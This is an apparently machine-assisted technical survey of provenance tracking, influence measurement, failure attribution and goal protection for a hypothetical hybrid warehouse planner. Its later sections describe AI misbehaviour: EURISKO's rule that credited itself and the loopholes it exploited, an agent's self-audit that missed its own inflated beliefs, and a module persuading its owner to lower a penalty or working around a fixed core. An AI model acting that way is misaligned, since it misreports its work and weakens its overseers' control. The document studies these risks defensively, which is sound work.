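De Kleer's own system attaches to each conclusion the smallest sets of assumptions that are enough to support it. H has the set {L}, and B has {L} and {W}. To find out what would hold without L, the system looks for conclusions that have a set without L, and nothing has to be withdrawn first. An auditor can therefore compare the planner's conclusions with and without the label, which is awkward in Doyle's system because it keeps only one consistent state at a time. But the sets can multiply, and a conclusion that needs ten premises, each with two independent supports, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them.

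Both systems can track only the inferences that another program reports to them. They could mark program 388's score as unsupported, but the program's code would still put toolboxes on vases, and its descendants' code might too.

### Missing links in agent memory

Language-model agents recently gained a version of this mechanism. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that check software before publishing it and remember the verdicts. A library might depend on a component that depended on a signing key. When someone revoked the key, the notice named only the key. An agent with a memory of plain facts published 62% of the items affected by a failure further up such a chain. Each of these items had a stored verdict that was true when the agent wrote it.

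The system, Tether, stores with each verdict the exact versions of the items it depends on. When the agent later reads the verdict, Tether follows these links through the whole store and shows the verdict as unsettled if anything it depends on, directly or indirectly, has failed or has a newer version. Tether reduced unsafe publications to 0.3% and used 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Discarding every verdict after any failure was just as safe but took 32% more checks than Tether. Tether needlessly withdrew about one in ten of the verdicts that still held.

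The links must be recorded, however. When users mentioned a dependency in a different conversation from the verdict, the rate of unsafe publications rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. Agents published 1 of 370 failing items when the chain of links was complete, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. When a weaker language model kept the records, the rate was 30%.

PACMI avoided this difficulty because people supplied its links. Even so, passing withdrawals down the chain reduced wrong answers only from 11 to 3 in 300, which could be chance (p = 0.057). Each test had just six old memories, so the model usually saw the new evidence anyway. The benefit may be larger in a big store, which this experiment didn't test.

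A link is also only a reason to recheck an entry. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system that first proposes entries a new observation might have invalidated, then checks each one against the original observations. For example, a change of destination may cancel a travel plan, but a later conversation about trains doesn't.

### How much each kind of module can report

An inference module can record exactly which rule it applied to which entries, so anyone can repeat the step. It is the only one of the planner's modules whose record also explains the result.

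The log of an evolutionary search can show exactly which programs a program descended from, but not why it did well. Program 388 came from programs 210 and 305, and the log can hold every edit between them. If one edit causes a sudden jump in score, as when one of Poudel and colleagues' evolved rules began keeping all its data, an auditor can easily find that edit in the log. Usually, though, there are many edits and the gains are small. Some edits do nothing and survive because they are in the same program as a useful one. A score may also have risen because a label changed, so every score needs a link to the version of the store used to compute it.

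Crossover makes ancestry less informative with every generation. A program has two parents, up to four grandparents and, seven generations back, up to 128 ancestors, which is more than an archive of 100 programs can hold. After a few weeks, an auditor may find that most of the old archive contributed to program 388, so its ancestry does little to narrow the search.

For a neural network, the equivalent list is complete from the start but nearly useless. Version 14's label for the vase has all 10,000 training records as parents, and training has blended them into the same weights.

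### Which training examples mattered?

Training-data attribution tries to rank those parents. The most studied methods use influence functions, which estimate how an output would change if the network had trained without one example. Actually retraining the network once per example would be far too slow. For a training document d and a question q, the score is

influence(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

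L is the network's error, and ∇L(d) lists how the error on d responds to a small change in each weight. The matrix H describes how sharply the training error curves as the weights move. The score is high when adjusting the weights to fit d would also reduce the error on q.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested how well such scores work when the right answer is known. They trained a language model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so it could have learned them only from the documents they supplied. They used each method to search for those documents. With one document per fact, one method, TRAK, found about 90% of them. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found fewer than 10%. A second method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the question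 reduced TRAK's score to nearly zero.

One problem is that a document's score averages over all its words, but only a few contain the evidence. The standard error measure also weakens the signal from those words. If the network gives a word probability p, the usual gradient is (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds, so once the network has learned to predict a word with 99% confidence, only 1% of the signal remains. Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds and counted only the highest-scoring words. Across several methods, this raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. In one hard setting, the simplest method went from 1% to 100%.

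Keyword search had done well throughout because the invented names were distinctive, but it would not help with the vase. If the network rated the vase sturdy after seeing hundreds of sturdy goods in plain boxes, the examples that mattered look like photograph 17 but may share no words with it. Removing any one of them would barely change the label, for the same reason that leave-one-out credit gives nothing to either of two interchangeable modules. The useful answer here is a group of examples, and the standard methods did worst on groups in the 50-document tests.

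An attribution score is useful for choosing which records to inspect first, but it is a poor basis for assigning blame. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that a training example may score highly because of a feature that is only correlated with the one an auditor cares about. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the data. Different families of methods can also disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) points out that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever one supports a preferred claim.

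Yu and colleagues trained each model once on a fixed set of documents, but in a hybrid system the planner's labels help shape the next week's training data. An auditor who follows a label back through three weekends therefore needs three attributions in a row. If each has a 70% chance of picking the right source, independently of the others, the chance that all three are right is about 34%.

### Shared memory with rules for access

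Several 2026 systems put provenance to work while agents are running, together with rules about who may read an entry and which version is current. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, define four failures that such a memory should prevent:

- Unauthorised leakage: an agent retrieves an entry that it has no right to see.
- Stale propagation: an agent keeps using an old value after another agent has updated it.
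- Contradiction persistence: incompatible entries both remain active.
- Provenance collapse: nobody can trace an entry to its origin.

The researchers tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service that their own group built. It did best on provenance. The test program wrote 50 chains of four entries, and the service reconstructed all 50 with the right author for each entry. Each step back took about 0.3 seconds. The researchers had to stay below the service's limit of ten writes a second, because faster runs lost entries and broke the chains. At that limit, the planner would need more than eight minutes to store 5,000 new labels after a retraining, and the other modules would read a mixture of old and new labels in the meantime.

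A flaw in access control let an agent confined to its own team fetch another team's entry by requesting it by number, even though the service had correctly identified the agent. After the operators fixed the flaw, 36 further attempts all failed.

The contradiction test is the most relevant to a hybrid system. In all 90 cases where the service accepted two conflicting entries, the newer one replaced the older. But a duplicate filter had already rejected 206 of the 400 writes, partly because a contradiction often looks almost identical to the entry it contradicts and partly because the test data were repetitive. The researchers could not separate the two causes. "Mug set, fragile, 0.30" differs from "mug set, fragile, 0.92" by two digits, so a filter like this could reject the correction and keep the mistake.

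The median write in this test took 1.8 seconds, and the slowest one in a hundred took about 19 seconds. In a separate test with little traffic, a new entry was visible to the next search. Margalit and colleagues did not test whether the service keeps customers' data separate or compare MemClaw with other systems. Their test program supplied the parent of every entry, so the 50 chains show that the service keeps the links it receives. Tether's results suggest that getting agents to record the right links is harder.

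MAP-Graph also checks an entry's ancestry before an agent acts on it. In 2,700 artificial tasks, 1.5% ended in an unsafe action, compared with 20.8% for a system that had the same details about each entry but did not check its ancestry. Removing the check on who may read what raised overall success from 95% to 96%, because agents had more information to work with, but every unauthorised read that the researchers observed went through. An auditor who looked only at outcomes would have preferred the version without that check. The software cleared its memory between tasks, so the experiment did not test a memory that grows for months.

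A long-lived store also has to compress old entries. If the planner condenses 500 delivery records into "mugs travel well" and drops the links to them, a later auditor can trace a broken mug to that sentence but not to the records behind it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent agent memory, finds that most systems log provenance for accountability, but few keep it in a form they could use to delete or roll back what came from a bad entry. It identifies summarising as the least-studied area.

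## How can one part's influence be measured, and what do audits miss?

A complete log can show that the search module read the vase's fragility label before packing crate 812, but not whether the label affected how the module packed the crate. If the crate held nothing heavy, the module would have packed it the same way with any label.

Counting how often a part was involved in failures doesn't measure its influence. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found that 84.9% of 9,199 successful attacks on language-model agents had reached the agent through responses from outside services. This figure mostly reflects the test's design, because the designers had put the attack in such responses in 84.6% of the tasks that the researchers could classify. After adjustment for the kind of attack, the odds of success for attacks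 in these responses were 1.15 times those for attacks hidden in local files, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show that either route was more effective.

To show influence, an engineer has to change something and see what happens. The influence of module i on module j is the share of j's decisions that change when the engineer replaces i's entries with a neutral baseline and runs the system again:

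I(i → j) = decisions of j that differ between the two runs / decisions compared

If replacing the neural module's labels changes how the search module packs 20 of 100 crates, the influence is 0.20. This figure applies only to those 100 crates and those replacement labels, and good and bad changes raise it equally.

### Running the experiment

The procedure has five steps.

1. Take a snapshot of the store, together with the modules' weights and anything else that affects what happens next.
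2. Choose the baseline that will replace module i's entries.
3. Fix the random seeds, the starting numbers from which software generates its "random" choices.
4. Run the system from the snapshot twice, once unchanged and once with the baseline in place, and count the decisions that differ.
5. Do all this with every module frozen, so that nothing learns, and then again with the modules free to learn.

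The choice of baseline can determine the result. Deleting the planner's labels is a poor choice because the inference module forbids stacking only when a label exceeds 0.5. Without labels it forbids nothing, so the test would measure the effect of having no labels. Giving every product a label of 0.40 has the same problem. Shuffling the labels among the products works better because it changes which products count as fragile but not how many. The engineer could also restore the owner's old hand-written labels, which would show what difference the network has made since then.

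The baseline should also keep the author's name on each entry, at least where a language model reads the store. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers moved a wrong claim, word for word, out of a model's own reasoning and attributed it to a user, a tool or a memory. The rate at which models openly corrected the claim rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. Changing the attribution would not affect a logic engine that ignores authorship.

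Seeds are easy to misuse when restoring a run from a snapshot. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of 24 states in a test environment where tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed script chose the actions, so no language model added randomness. They restored each snapshot with the original run's seed and let it continue. Of the 24 restored runs, 9 departed from the original when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 did when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the restored runs started the sequence of random numbers from the beginning, while the original run had already used part of it. Saving the position in the sequence removed every difference.

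Two simpler checks, comparing restored copies with one another and comparing final grades, would have missed this fault. Five copies restored from the same snapshot agreed in all 24 states because they shared the error, and the final grade was the same every time. In the planner, a restored search module might try different mutations from the original, and the engineer would wrongly blame the labels for the difference. Each module also needs its own sequence of random numbers, because if modules share one, an extra draw by one module will shift every later draw in the others.

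An engineer may be unable to replay a run exactly when an outside provider runs the language model. The engineer then needs several unchanged runs to measure how much the results vary. If two unchanged runs differ in 4 decisions out of 100, a difference of 5 after one part is replaced does not show that the part influenced the decisions.

The frozen run measures the entries' current effect, and the free run also includes the effect of what other modules learn from them. Suppose the new labels change 20 packing decisions on the first day. After four weeks of learning, the archive has filled with programs evolved under different scores, and 45 decisions differ. Restoring the original labels would not immediately undo the extra 25. The baseline has to stay in place for all four weeks, or the neural module will overwrite it on the first weekend. The free run also needs breakage reports for crates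 that nobody shipped, which must come from a simulation or trial deliveries.

### Influence through a third module

The neural module's labels can affect the search module in two ways. Some packing programs read the labels directly, for example to sort goods by fragility. The labels also determine the inference module's stacking statements, which the search module reads. An engineer can separate the two effects by controlling which version of each entry the search module reads.

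| Labels the search module reads | Stacking statements it reads | Decisions changed out of 100 | What this measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| baseline | derived from the baseline labels | 20 | total influence |
| baseline | original | 5 | direct influence |
| original | derived from the baseline labels | 12 | influence through the inference module |

Changing each route separately accounts for 17 of the 20 decisions. The other three change only when both routes change, perhaps because either a label or a stacking statement was enough to keep a toolbox off a mug. If most of the influence passes through the stacking rule, editing the packing programs will repair little.

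A module's influence can also pass through the world outside the store. Once a toolbox is standing on the vase, correcting the label in a copy of the store does not move the toolbox. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that if an engineer edits only what an agent sees, and does so after the damage has happened, the test measures the direct effect of the record. To measure the total effect, the engineer must start the copy from a point before the module wrote the false label.

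Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a test in which coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs in one codebase. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the testers reset the code to a correct state before each one, but 36.5% when the agents inherited the results of their own earlier work.

Such experiments are still rare. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found a single paper that restored a working intermediate state and continued the same agent from it, and the other found three. All of this work is on language-model agents. The procedure can be used on a hybrid system with little change, since an engineer only needs to be able to copy the system and replace memory entries, but the effect sizes do not carry over.

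### When two modules write the same mistake

Suppose the neural module and the inference module each store the claim that one supplier's vases are sturdy. The neural module reached it by misjudging photographs of plain boxes, and the inference module by generalising from a week in which no vase happened to break. The search module puts heavy goods on a vase if it finds either entry. An engineer replaces the entries and reruns 100 packing decisions.

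| Entries replaced | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| the neural module's | 0 |
| the inference module's | 0 |
| both | 30 |

Testing one module at a time, like leave-one-out credit, would show no influence from either module, even though their entries together determine 30 out of 100 packings. Shapley values would assign 15 packings to each module, but calculating them also requires the run with both entries replaced.

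Duplicates like these should be common in a shared store, because modules are meant to build on one another's entries, but nobody seems to have measured their frequency. A deleted duplicate can also reappear. If the engineer deletes only the neural module's entry, the network may train on the inference module's version at the weekend and write the claim again.

The engineer therefore has to test pairs, and the number of pairs grows quickly. For n items it is n(n − 1)/2.

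| Items | Single tests | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 modules | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 20 entries | 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 10,000 entries | 10,000 | 49,995,000 | about 167 billion |

At one minute per run, testing every pair among 20 entries takes a little over three hours. Testing every pair among 10,000 entries takes 95 years and would still miss a false claim that three modules had written.

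An engineer who already knows which decisions look wrong can use a faster method. Suppose provenance records narrow the possible causes to 20 entries. The engineer replaces all 20 at once and confirms that the 30 bad packings change. Then the engineer restores the entries one at a time, replacing an entry again only if the bad packings return. After 21 runs, only the two false entries are still replaced. The method finds one group of entries that matters, but there may be others. It also needs a baseline that keeps the planner working when all 20 entries are missing.

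### Which agent, and which step?

Most tools for tracing failures analyze the log without rerunning anything. Several benchmarks test how well this works for language-model agents. The best known, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed runs by teams of agents. The task is to identify which agent was responsible and at which step. The answer is supposed to be the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. But *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) notes that people chose the answers by inspecting the logs, without testing whether the corrections would have worked.

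*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark built from 220 natural failures. Its logs include what each agent read as well as what it wrote, and testers can rerun the systems. One method found the step that caused the failure in 30% of cases with everything available, but in only 17% without the agents' inputs and the description of the system. Rerunning the system from suspected steps helped less, raising accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% for identifying the step and from 65.9% to 66.7% for identifying the agent. The reruns tested only candidates the method had already picked from the log, so they could not find a step it had overlooked.

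Who&When Pro instead replays runs up to a chosen step and plants one error there, so the right answer is known. A tool that *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained on a language model's internal activity found the planted step in 91.42% of cases. A much simpler tool from *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which ranks the steps by their words and word fragments, found it in 90.86%.

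Natural failures are much harder to attribute. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested leading commercial models on Who&When logs. On the longer logs, which came from a hand-designed team of agents, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.14% of cases, but no model found the right step in more than 39.29%. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 28 logs. On all 58 logs of this kind, the method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) scored 74.14% for the agent and 32.76% for the step. *CoEvo-RSI* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores on TraceElephant. In its comparison, one system was best at naming the agent and another at finding the step.

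| Benchmark | Failures | Best accuracy, agent | Best accuracy, step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-designed team | natural | 82.14% (Zheng and colleagues) | 39.29% (Zheng and colleagues) |
| Who&When, automatically assembled teams | natural | 68.80% (an earlier method, cited by Liao and colleagues) | 52.38% (Zheng and colleagues) |
| TraceElephant | natural | 70.78% (Su and colleagues) | 38.36% (Su and colleagues) |
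| Who&When Pro | planted | 85.14% (Duan and colleagues) | 91.42% (Jin and colleagues) |

Scores on planted errors are probably a poor guide to performance on real ones. Duan and colleagues' tool scored 90.86% on Who&When Pro but only 27.06% on TraceElephant, although they had trained it on examples from both. With the content words masked, it still found 86.75% of planted errors, which suggests that planted errors have a recognisable form whatever their content. On types of agent system that it had not seen in training, it found 49.03% of planted errors, slightly fewer than the 49.38% it would have found by always blaming the last step.

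The right answer also depends on the definition of fault. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. Under Who&When's rule, the agent that invented the fact is at fault if correcting it would have saved the run. Under TraceElephant's rule, the checker is at fault, because the run could still have recovered until the check failed. Even with a rule to follow, TraceElephant's annotators agreed only moderately at first, scoring 0.64 for steps and 0.72 for agents, where 1 is perfect agreement.

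Both rules pick out a single decisive step, which can be misleading when mistakes are redundant. In the sturdy-vase case, correcting either false entry alone changes nothing. The only single correction that saves a vase comes at the end, when the search module puts a toolbox on it. Who&When's rule would therefore assign the failure to the search module, even though it acted correctly on the entries it read.

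These tools are more useful for choosing what to test. On 126 natural failures, Duan and colleagues' tool ranked the right step among its top three 77.78% of the time. An engineer could rerun the system from each of those three steps, which takes far less work than testing every step. None of the benchmarks includes an evolutionary search that changes its own programs, so their accuracy figures should not be applied to a full hybrid system.

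### An agent that audited its own beliefs

Researchers can also ask a system to find its own mistakes. The best evidence from the Hyperon line is the belief audit in Goertzel's post *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*. Patrick Hammer asked an OmegaClaw agent to audit its beliefs about itself, and it recorded seven as honestly as it could. A colleague, Kevin, then challenged them.

The post gives two versions of the result. In one, five of the seven beliefs were inflated, and the agent learned this only through Kevin's challenge. In the other, the agent says that its own audit caught none of the inflated beliefs and that Kevin caught two out of seven, or about 0.286. In both versions, the self-audit found nothing. Both could be true if Kevin exposed two inflated beliefs and the other three came to light later, but the post doesn't say so.

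Goertzel's explanation is that the agent keeps its knowledge in compartments. Each belief looked sound beside the others in its context, and no single context held enough information to show the inflation. The planner has the same weakness, because each module can pass its own checks while the mugs still break.

One incident can show that it's possible for a self-audit to miss every error, but not how often this happens. An agent with a 45% chance of catching each inflated belief, independently of the others, would still miss all five about one time in twenty. The account comes from the agent and its developer, and it doesn't list the beliefs or give the standard for calling one inflated. It also doesn't separate the effect of having an outsider from the effect of asking better questions, since the agent might have caught some of the errors itself if given Kevin's questions.

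### How much must an audit see?

The incident led to a mathematical result. Goertzel had used language models to write a paper arguing that honesty is usually the best policy for agents that can inspect and modify themselves. The agent objected that the argument assumed it could detect its own dishonesty, and cited the seven beliefs as evidence that it couldn't. Goertzel agreed and added a theorem about audits that compare beliefs across contexts:

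H ≤ (ε + K + 2λζ) / (λθ − B)

- H is the total amount of dishonesty, including inflated beliefs that the agent can't see.
- λ is the penalty for each unit of dishonesty that an audit exposes.
- θ is the share of the hidden dishonesty that audits expose.
- ζ is the audit noise, or how far an audit's reading may be off.
- K is the extra cost of running the audits.
- B is the cost of honestly repairing one unit of dishonesty.
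- ε has no definition in the post. The formula works if it stands for how far the agent's choice may fall short of the best one available.

A short derivation shows where the formula comes from. Compare the agent's present behaviour with a repaired version that is fully honest. The audits read at least θH − ζ for the present behaviour, so its penalty is at least λ(θH − ζ). The repair costs at most BH + K, and noise may still produce a penalty of λζ afterwards. If the agent keeps its present behaviour although it always picks the cheaper option to within ε, then

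λ(θH − ζ) ≤ BH + K + λζ + ε

Collecting the terms with H on the left gives H(λθ − B) ≤ ε + K + 2λζ. If λθ is greater than B, dividing by λθ − B gives the bound. If λθ is smaller than B, accepting the expected penalty is less of a burden than making the repair, and the inequality holds for any amount of dishonesty.

For example, let H range from 0 (full honesty) to 1 (the worst case), and let λ = 10, B = 2, ε = 0.1, K = 0.3 and ζ = 0.02. The numerator is then 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.8. These numbers are invented, but the values of θ in most of the rows below correspond to different interpretations of the incident.

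| θ | Reading of the incident | λθ − B | Bound on H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the challenge exposed all five inflated beliefs | 8 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | it exposed two of the five | 2 | 0.40 |
| 0.286 | the agent's own figure, two of seven | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 0.2 | none; this is the break-even point | 0 | no guarantee |
| 0 | the self-audit alone | −2 | no guarantee |

The agent calculated 0.286 by dividing by all seven beliefs, but the formula needs the share of the *inflated* ones. Using that share, the two versions of the story give bounds of 0.10 and 0.40, so one incident is not enough to estimate θ.

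A larger penalty λ helps only if the audits detect something, because when θ is zero, λθ is zero for any λ. When θ is 0.4, raising λ from 10 to 100 lowers the bound from 0.40 to about 0.12. No penalty can lower it below 2ζ/θ, which is 0.10 here, because a larger penalty also amplifies the noise.

The formula also assumes θ is fixed, which is optimistic for a system with an evolutionary module. If audits examine the same entries every week, the search will favour programs whose faults lie elsewhere, and θ will fall. Choosing the entries at random makes the audits harder to evade.

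### Checks on a schedule

Goertzel and the agent concluded that audits across contexts must run on a schedule, because the compartments keep the agent from noticing the contradictions that would otherwise prompt an audit. OmegaClaw already had one scheduled check, which compared stored memories with the original episodes but did not test whether beliefs in different contexts contradicted each other. When Goertzel last asked, the agent had built an audit for this, but it was not yet running in the agent's main loop. There is no evidence yet on whether it works.

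Weak audits can still work if they are repeated. In Goertzel's extended version of the theorem, hidden dishonesty shrinks towards zero if every round exposes and repairs a share of what remains and the leftover errors shrink too. If each round repairs 20% of what remains, about 11% of the original amount is left after ten rounds.

For the planner, a program outside the store could check 50 random pairs of related entries for contradictions every Sunday, with the entries in each pair coming from different modules. If 5% of these pairs conflict, the chance of finding at least one conflict is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The sample should include entries that never affect a finished crate, because Li and colleagues found that leaks were more common inside the agent teams than in their final answers.

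Comparing modules still won't catch a mistake they share. The two entries about the supplier's vases agree, so they would pass every Sunday. Finding that error requires scheduled checks of the goods, such as opening a few of the supplier's boxes each week and testing what is inside.

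## Can goals be protected in a memory that every part can change?

An audit detects a change to the goal only after it has happened. The two main ideas for preventing such a change are to keep the goal where no module can write, and to let the modules write anywhere but build the system so that it keeps returning to its goal.

### A core that no module can edit

Lenat tried the first idea after H59, the rule that added its own name to other rules' discoveries. He gave EURISKO a small layer of code that the rest of the program could not modify. He describes this remedy in only one sentence of his paper and does not say what the layer contained or whether such tricks stopped, so this is weak evidence that protection works.

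Before that, almost everything in EURISKO was open to change. Even the loop that chose a task, carried it out and reviewed the result was an entry in the knowledge base. Lenat wanted the program to improve this loop, but its attempts always produced bugs. A user's interruption joined the task list with a very high but finite priority, and only editable rules of courtesy made the program deal with it quickly. A new heuristic could therefore have made EURISKO slower to accept correction without changing any of its goals. For this reason, a protected core should include the owner's means of stopping the system.

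In the warehouse planner, the core could hold the goal entry, the scoring rule, the log of who wrote what, and a stop command. Modules could read these entries, but a separate program would reject any attempt to change them. The inference module could then no longer lower the penalty for a stacking breach from 5 points to 0.5. Chen found some evidence for this kind of protection in language-model agents, whose rule-breaking did not rise when the software kept a rule in a message that it never summarised.

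The core cannot protect the meaning of the goal's words, because that meaning depends on the neural module's labels. If the module mistook the shampoo for mugs, the system would still protect the shampoo, even with the goal entry locked. The owner could freeze the module too, but then it could not learn about new products.

A compromise is to protect some examples of what "fragile" means. Suppose people drop-test 200 products, and the core rejects any new version of the network that mislabels any of them. This fixes the meaning of "fragile" for those 200 products only. If retraining corrupts the labels of a random 1% of products, there is a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) that none of the 200 is affected and the core accepts the faulty network.

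### Do learning systems work around fixed rules?

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, doubts that any fixed core will hold in a system as capable as a person. He presents this doubt as a strong feeling and gives brief reasons. He argues that the adaptable parts will often find ways around the fixed ones, and that a capable system could ask, bribe or negotiate with people or other AI systems to change the parts it cannot change itself. He also thinks human values are too ambiguous and changeable for an exact copy of them to make a coherent goal.

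EURISKO's war game illustrates the first problem. The program held a copy of the rules as ordinary entries, but the organisers ran the tournament, so editing the copy would not have won a battle. EURISKO won by exploiting loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to remove the loopholes it had exploited, and EURISKO won again with a different fleet.

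This shows that a fixed rule can hold while its purpose is lost, but fixing the rules still helped. Because the organisers controlled the rules, they could prevent the easiest cheat, which was to rewrite them, and could close loopholes once they had seen them. A core can work the same way if the owner can change it but the modules cannot. It then needs only a reliable record of who may revise the goal, not a finished statement of human values. However, loopholes come to light through use, and in a warehouse each one may lead to some broken mugs.

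Persuasion is harder to guard against, because no lock on memory stops a module from writing a misleading report that convinces the owner to lower the penalty. The owner can insist on a trial with real crates before agreeing, but that safeguard depends on how people run the warehouse rather than on how the memory is protected.

Goertzel's own later plans include fixed parts. *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* describes a planned test environment, SelfLab, in which a simple rule-based program decides what the system is allowed to do. Learned components may speed up the reviews, but no argument they produce can gain them new permissions. The remaining disagreement is therefore about how much of the system should be fixed, and whether a fixed core can be enough.

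### A goal about changing goals

Goertzel's alternative in the 2024 paper is a "metagoal", a goal about how the system changes its other goals. The simplest version tells the system to make each round of goal changes smaller than the last. With G(t) for the goals at time t, N for the length of a round, and d for the distance between two sets of goals, the rule is

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t−N)), with c below 1.

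Goertzel argues that a system following this rule would tend to become a contraction. Let F stand for everything that a period of operation does to the system, including its changes to itself. F is a contraction if, for any two states x and y,

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y), with c below 1.

Two copies of such a system become more alike over time. If c is 0.8 and they start 10 units apart, they are at most 8 apart after one period and about 1.1 apart after ten. If the space of states is also complete, meaning that it has no missing points, a standard theorem guarantees that exactly one state stays the same under F and that the system approaches it from any starting point. Because real systems are partly random, Goertzel applies the idea to averages and probabilities. He expects goals to keep fluctuating slightly instead of settling completely.

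Nothing in the theorem makes the final state the one the owner wanted. Suppose the inference module revises the penalty p every month by the formula

p → 0.5p + 0.25

This is a contraction with c = 0.5. The penalty starts at the owner's 5 points, falls to 2.75, 1.63 and 1.06, and converges to 0.5. Each change is half the size of the one before, so the planner satisfies the metagoal for any c above 0.5 even though the penalty falls by 90%. A planner that started with a penalty of 50 would also end at 0.5, because the limit of a contraction doesn't depend on its starting point. The goals the designers supplied are part of that starting point, so to preserve them, the designers must build the intended goal into F and then protect F.

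The metagoal does limit the total drift, but the limit is useful only if the first change is small. If the first change has size δ, later changes add at most cδ, c²δ and so on, so the total is at most δ/(1 − c). In the example, the first change is 2.25 and c is 0.5, so the limit is 2.25/0.5 = 4.5, which is exactly the fall from 5 to 0.5.

Taken literally, the rule can also prevent the owner from correcting the goals. If the goals don't change at all for one round, the right-hand side is zero, and no later change can satisfy the rule.

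A later version allows some slack. Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, propose a design for conversational agents that must satisfy

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y) + ε

Over time, the distance between two copies then settles at no more than ε/(1 − c). With ε = 1, this bound is 5 units when c is 0.8 and 20 units when c is 0.95. The slack ε makes the condition easier to meet, but the bound becomes much looser as c approaches 1.

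### Why the condition is hard to meet or check

Goertzel calls his argument semi-formal and lists seven ways it could fail, several of which are normal conditions in a shared store. Like any common measure of error, the distance d must put labels, rules and programs on one scale. The condition also fails wherever a small difference has a large effect, as when a label crosses the stacking rule's threshold. Goertzel answers that probabilities can change smoothly even when individual decisions jump, but this helps only if there is enough noise around the threshold.

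Rare events can undo a contraction that looks secure. Suppose the distance between two copies halves in 99 weeks out of 100, but in the remaining week a bad retraining multiplies it by 60. The average factor is

0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 60 = 1.095

so the system is not contracting on average, though it does so in almost every week. An engineer who watched it for a year would have a 59% chance of never seeing the bad week.

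Following the metagoal also doesn't guarantee a contraction. Two copies of the planner could each make ever smaller changes and settle at different penalties, one at 5 and the other at 0.5. Goertzel lists this possibility, along with the risk that the system's other changes gradually weaken the metagoal's influence.

The simplest version avoids some of these problems by preventing the system from modifying the metagoal and the distance measure, so it relies on a fixed core of its own. Further versions let these change too, but only gradually. Goertzel also suggests hybrid metagoals, which allow faster change when the system has failed to meet its goals for a long time. If survival or growth seems impossible otherwise, the system may abandon both stability and gradual change. In the warehouse, the system could then respond to a long run of broken crates by relaxing its goal of not breaking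 things. Goertzel accepts that this offers no guarantee and aims only to improve the odds.

### A goal that grows back

In July 2026, Goertzel, in *Goals That Grow Back*, extended the idea from changes that a system chooses to changes that it merely undergoes, such as forgetting and damage. He distinguishes three ways of having a goal:

- A stored goal exists as a sentence somewhere in the system. It is easy to inspect and easy to delete.
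- A stable goal also survives the system's deliberate changes to itself.
- A possessed goal comes back after someone deletes the sentence, because the system's ordinary reasoning and memory rebuild it. It must regain control of behaviour as well as its wording.

Goertzel thinks OmegaClaw agents can possess goals because a goal they pursue spreads through their long-term memory, though this is his judgment rather than a measured result.

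To make the idea measurable, he imagines a dial that shows how far the system is from possessing the goal securely. Suppose 40 parts in the planner support the goal that goods arrive undamaged, including the goal sentence, reports of past breakages, and links to the scoring rule. The dial shows how many of these parts are missing or disconnected. If the goal sentence disappears but the reports survive, a repair rule derives the sentence again from them. If the sentence loses its link to the scoring rule, another rule restores the link. The system counts as possessing the goal only if its normal operation keeps lowering the dial's reading and damage raises the reading only in proportion to the amount of damage.

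Two mechanisms work together to protect the goal: a "gate" that checks deliberate changes, and a "weave" of memories and connections from which the goal can be rebuilt. Suppose the planner forgets 2 of the goal's 40 parts each week, and can rebuild missing parts only while no more than 20 are missing. With only the gate, it could block every deliberate change and still lose all 40 parts to forgetting in 20 weeks. The weave would let it recover forgotten parts, but without the gate, a single change could remove 25 parts at once and leave too few to rebuild from.

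Suppose deliberate changes disrupt another 3 parts a week, bringing the total loss to 5 a week. Two planners each start with 10 parts missing. One can repair up to 6 parts a week and the other only 4.

| Week | Parts missing with 6 repairs a week | Parts missing with 4 repairs a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 7 | 13 |
| 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 8 | 2 | 26 |
| 10 | 0 | 36 |
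| 11 | 0 | 40 |

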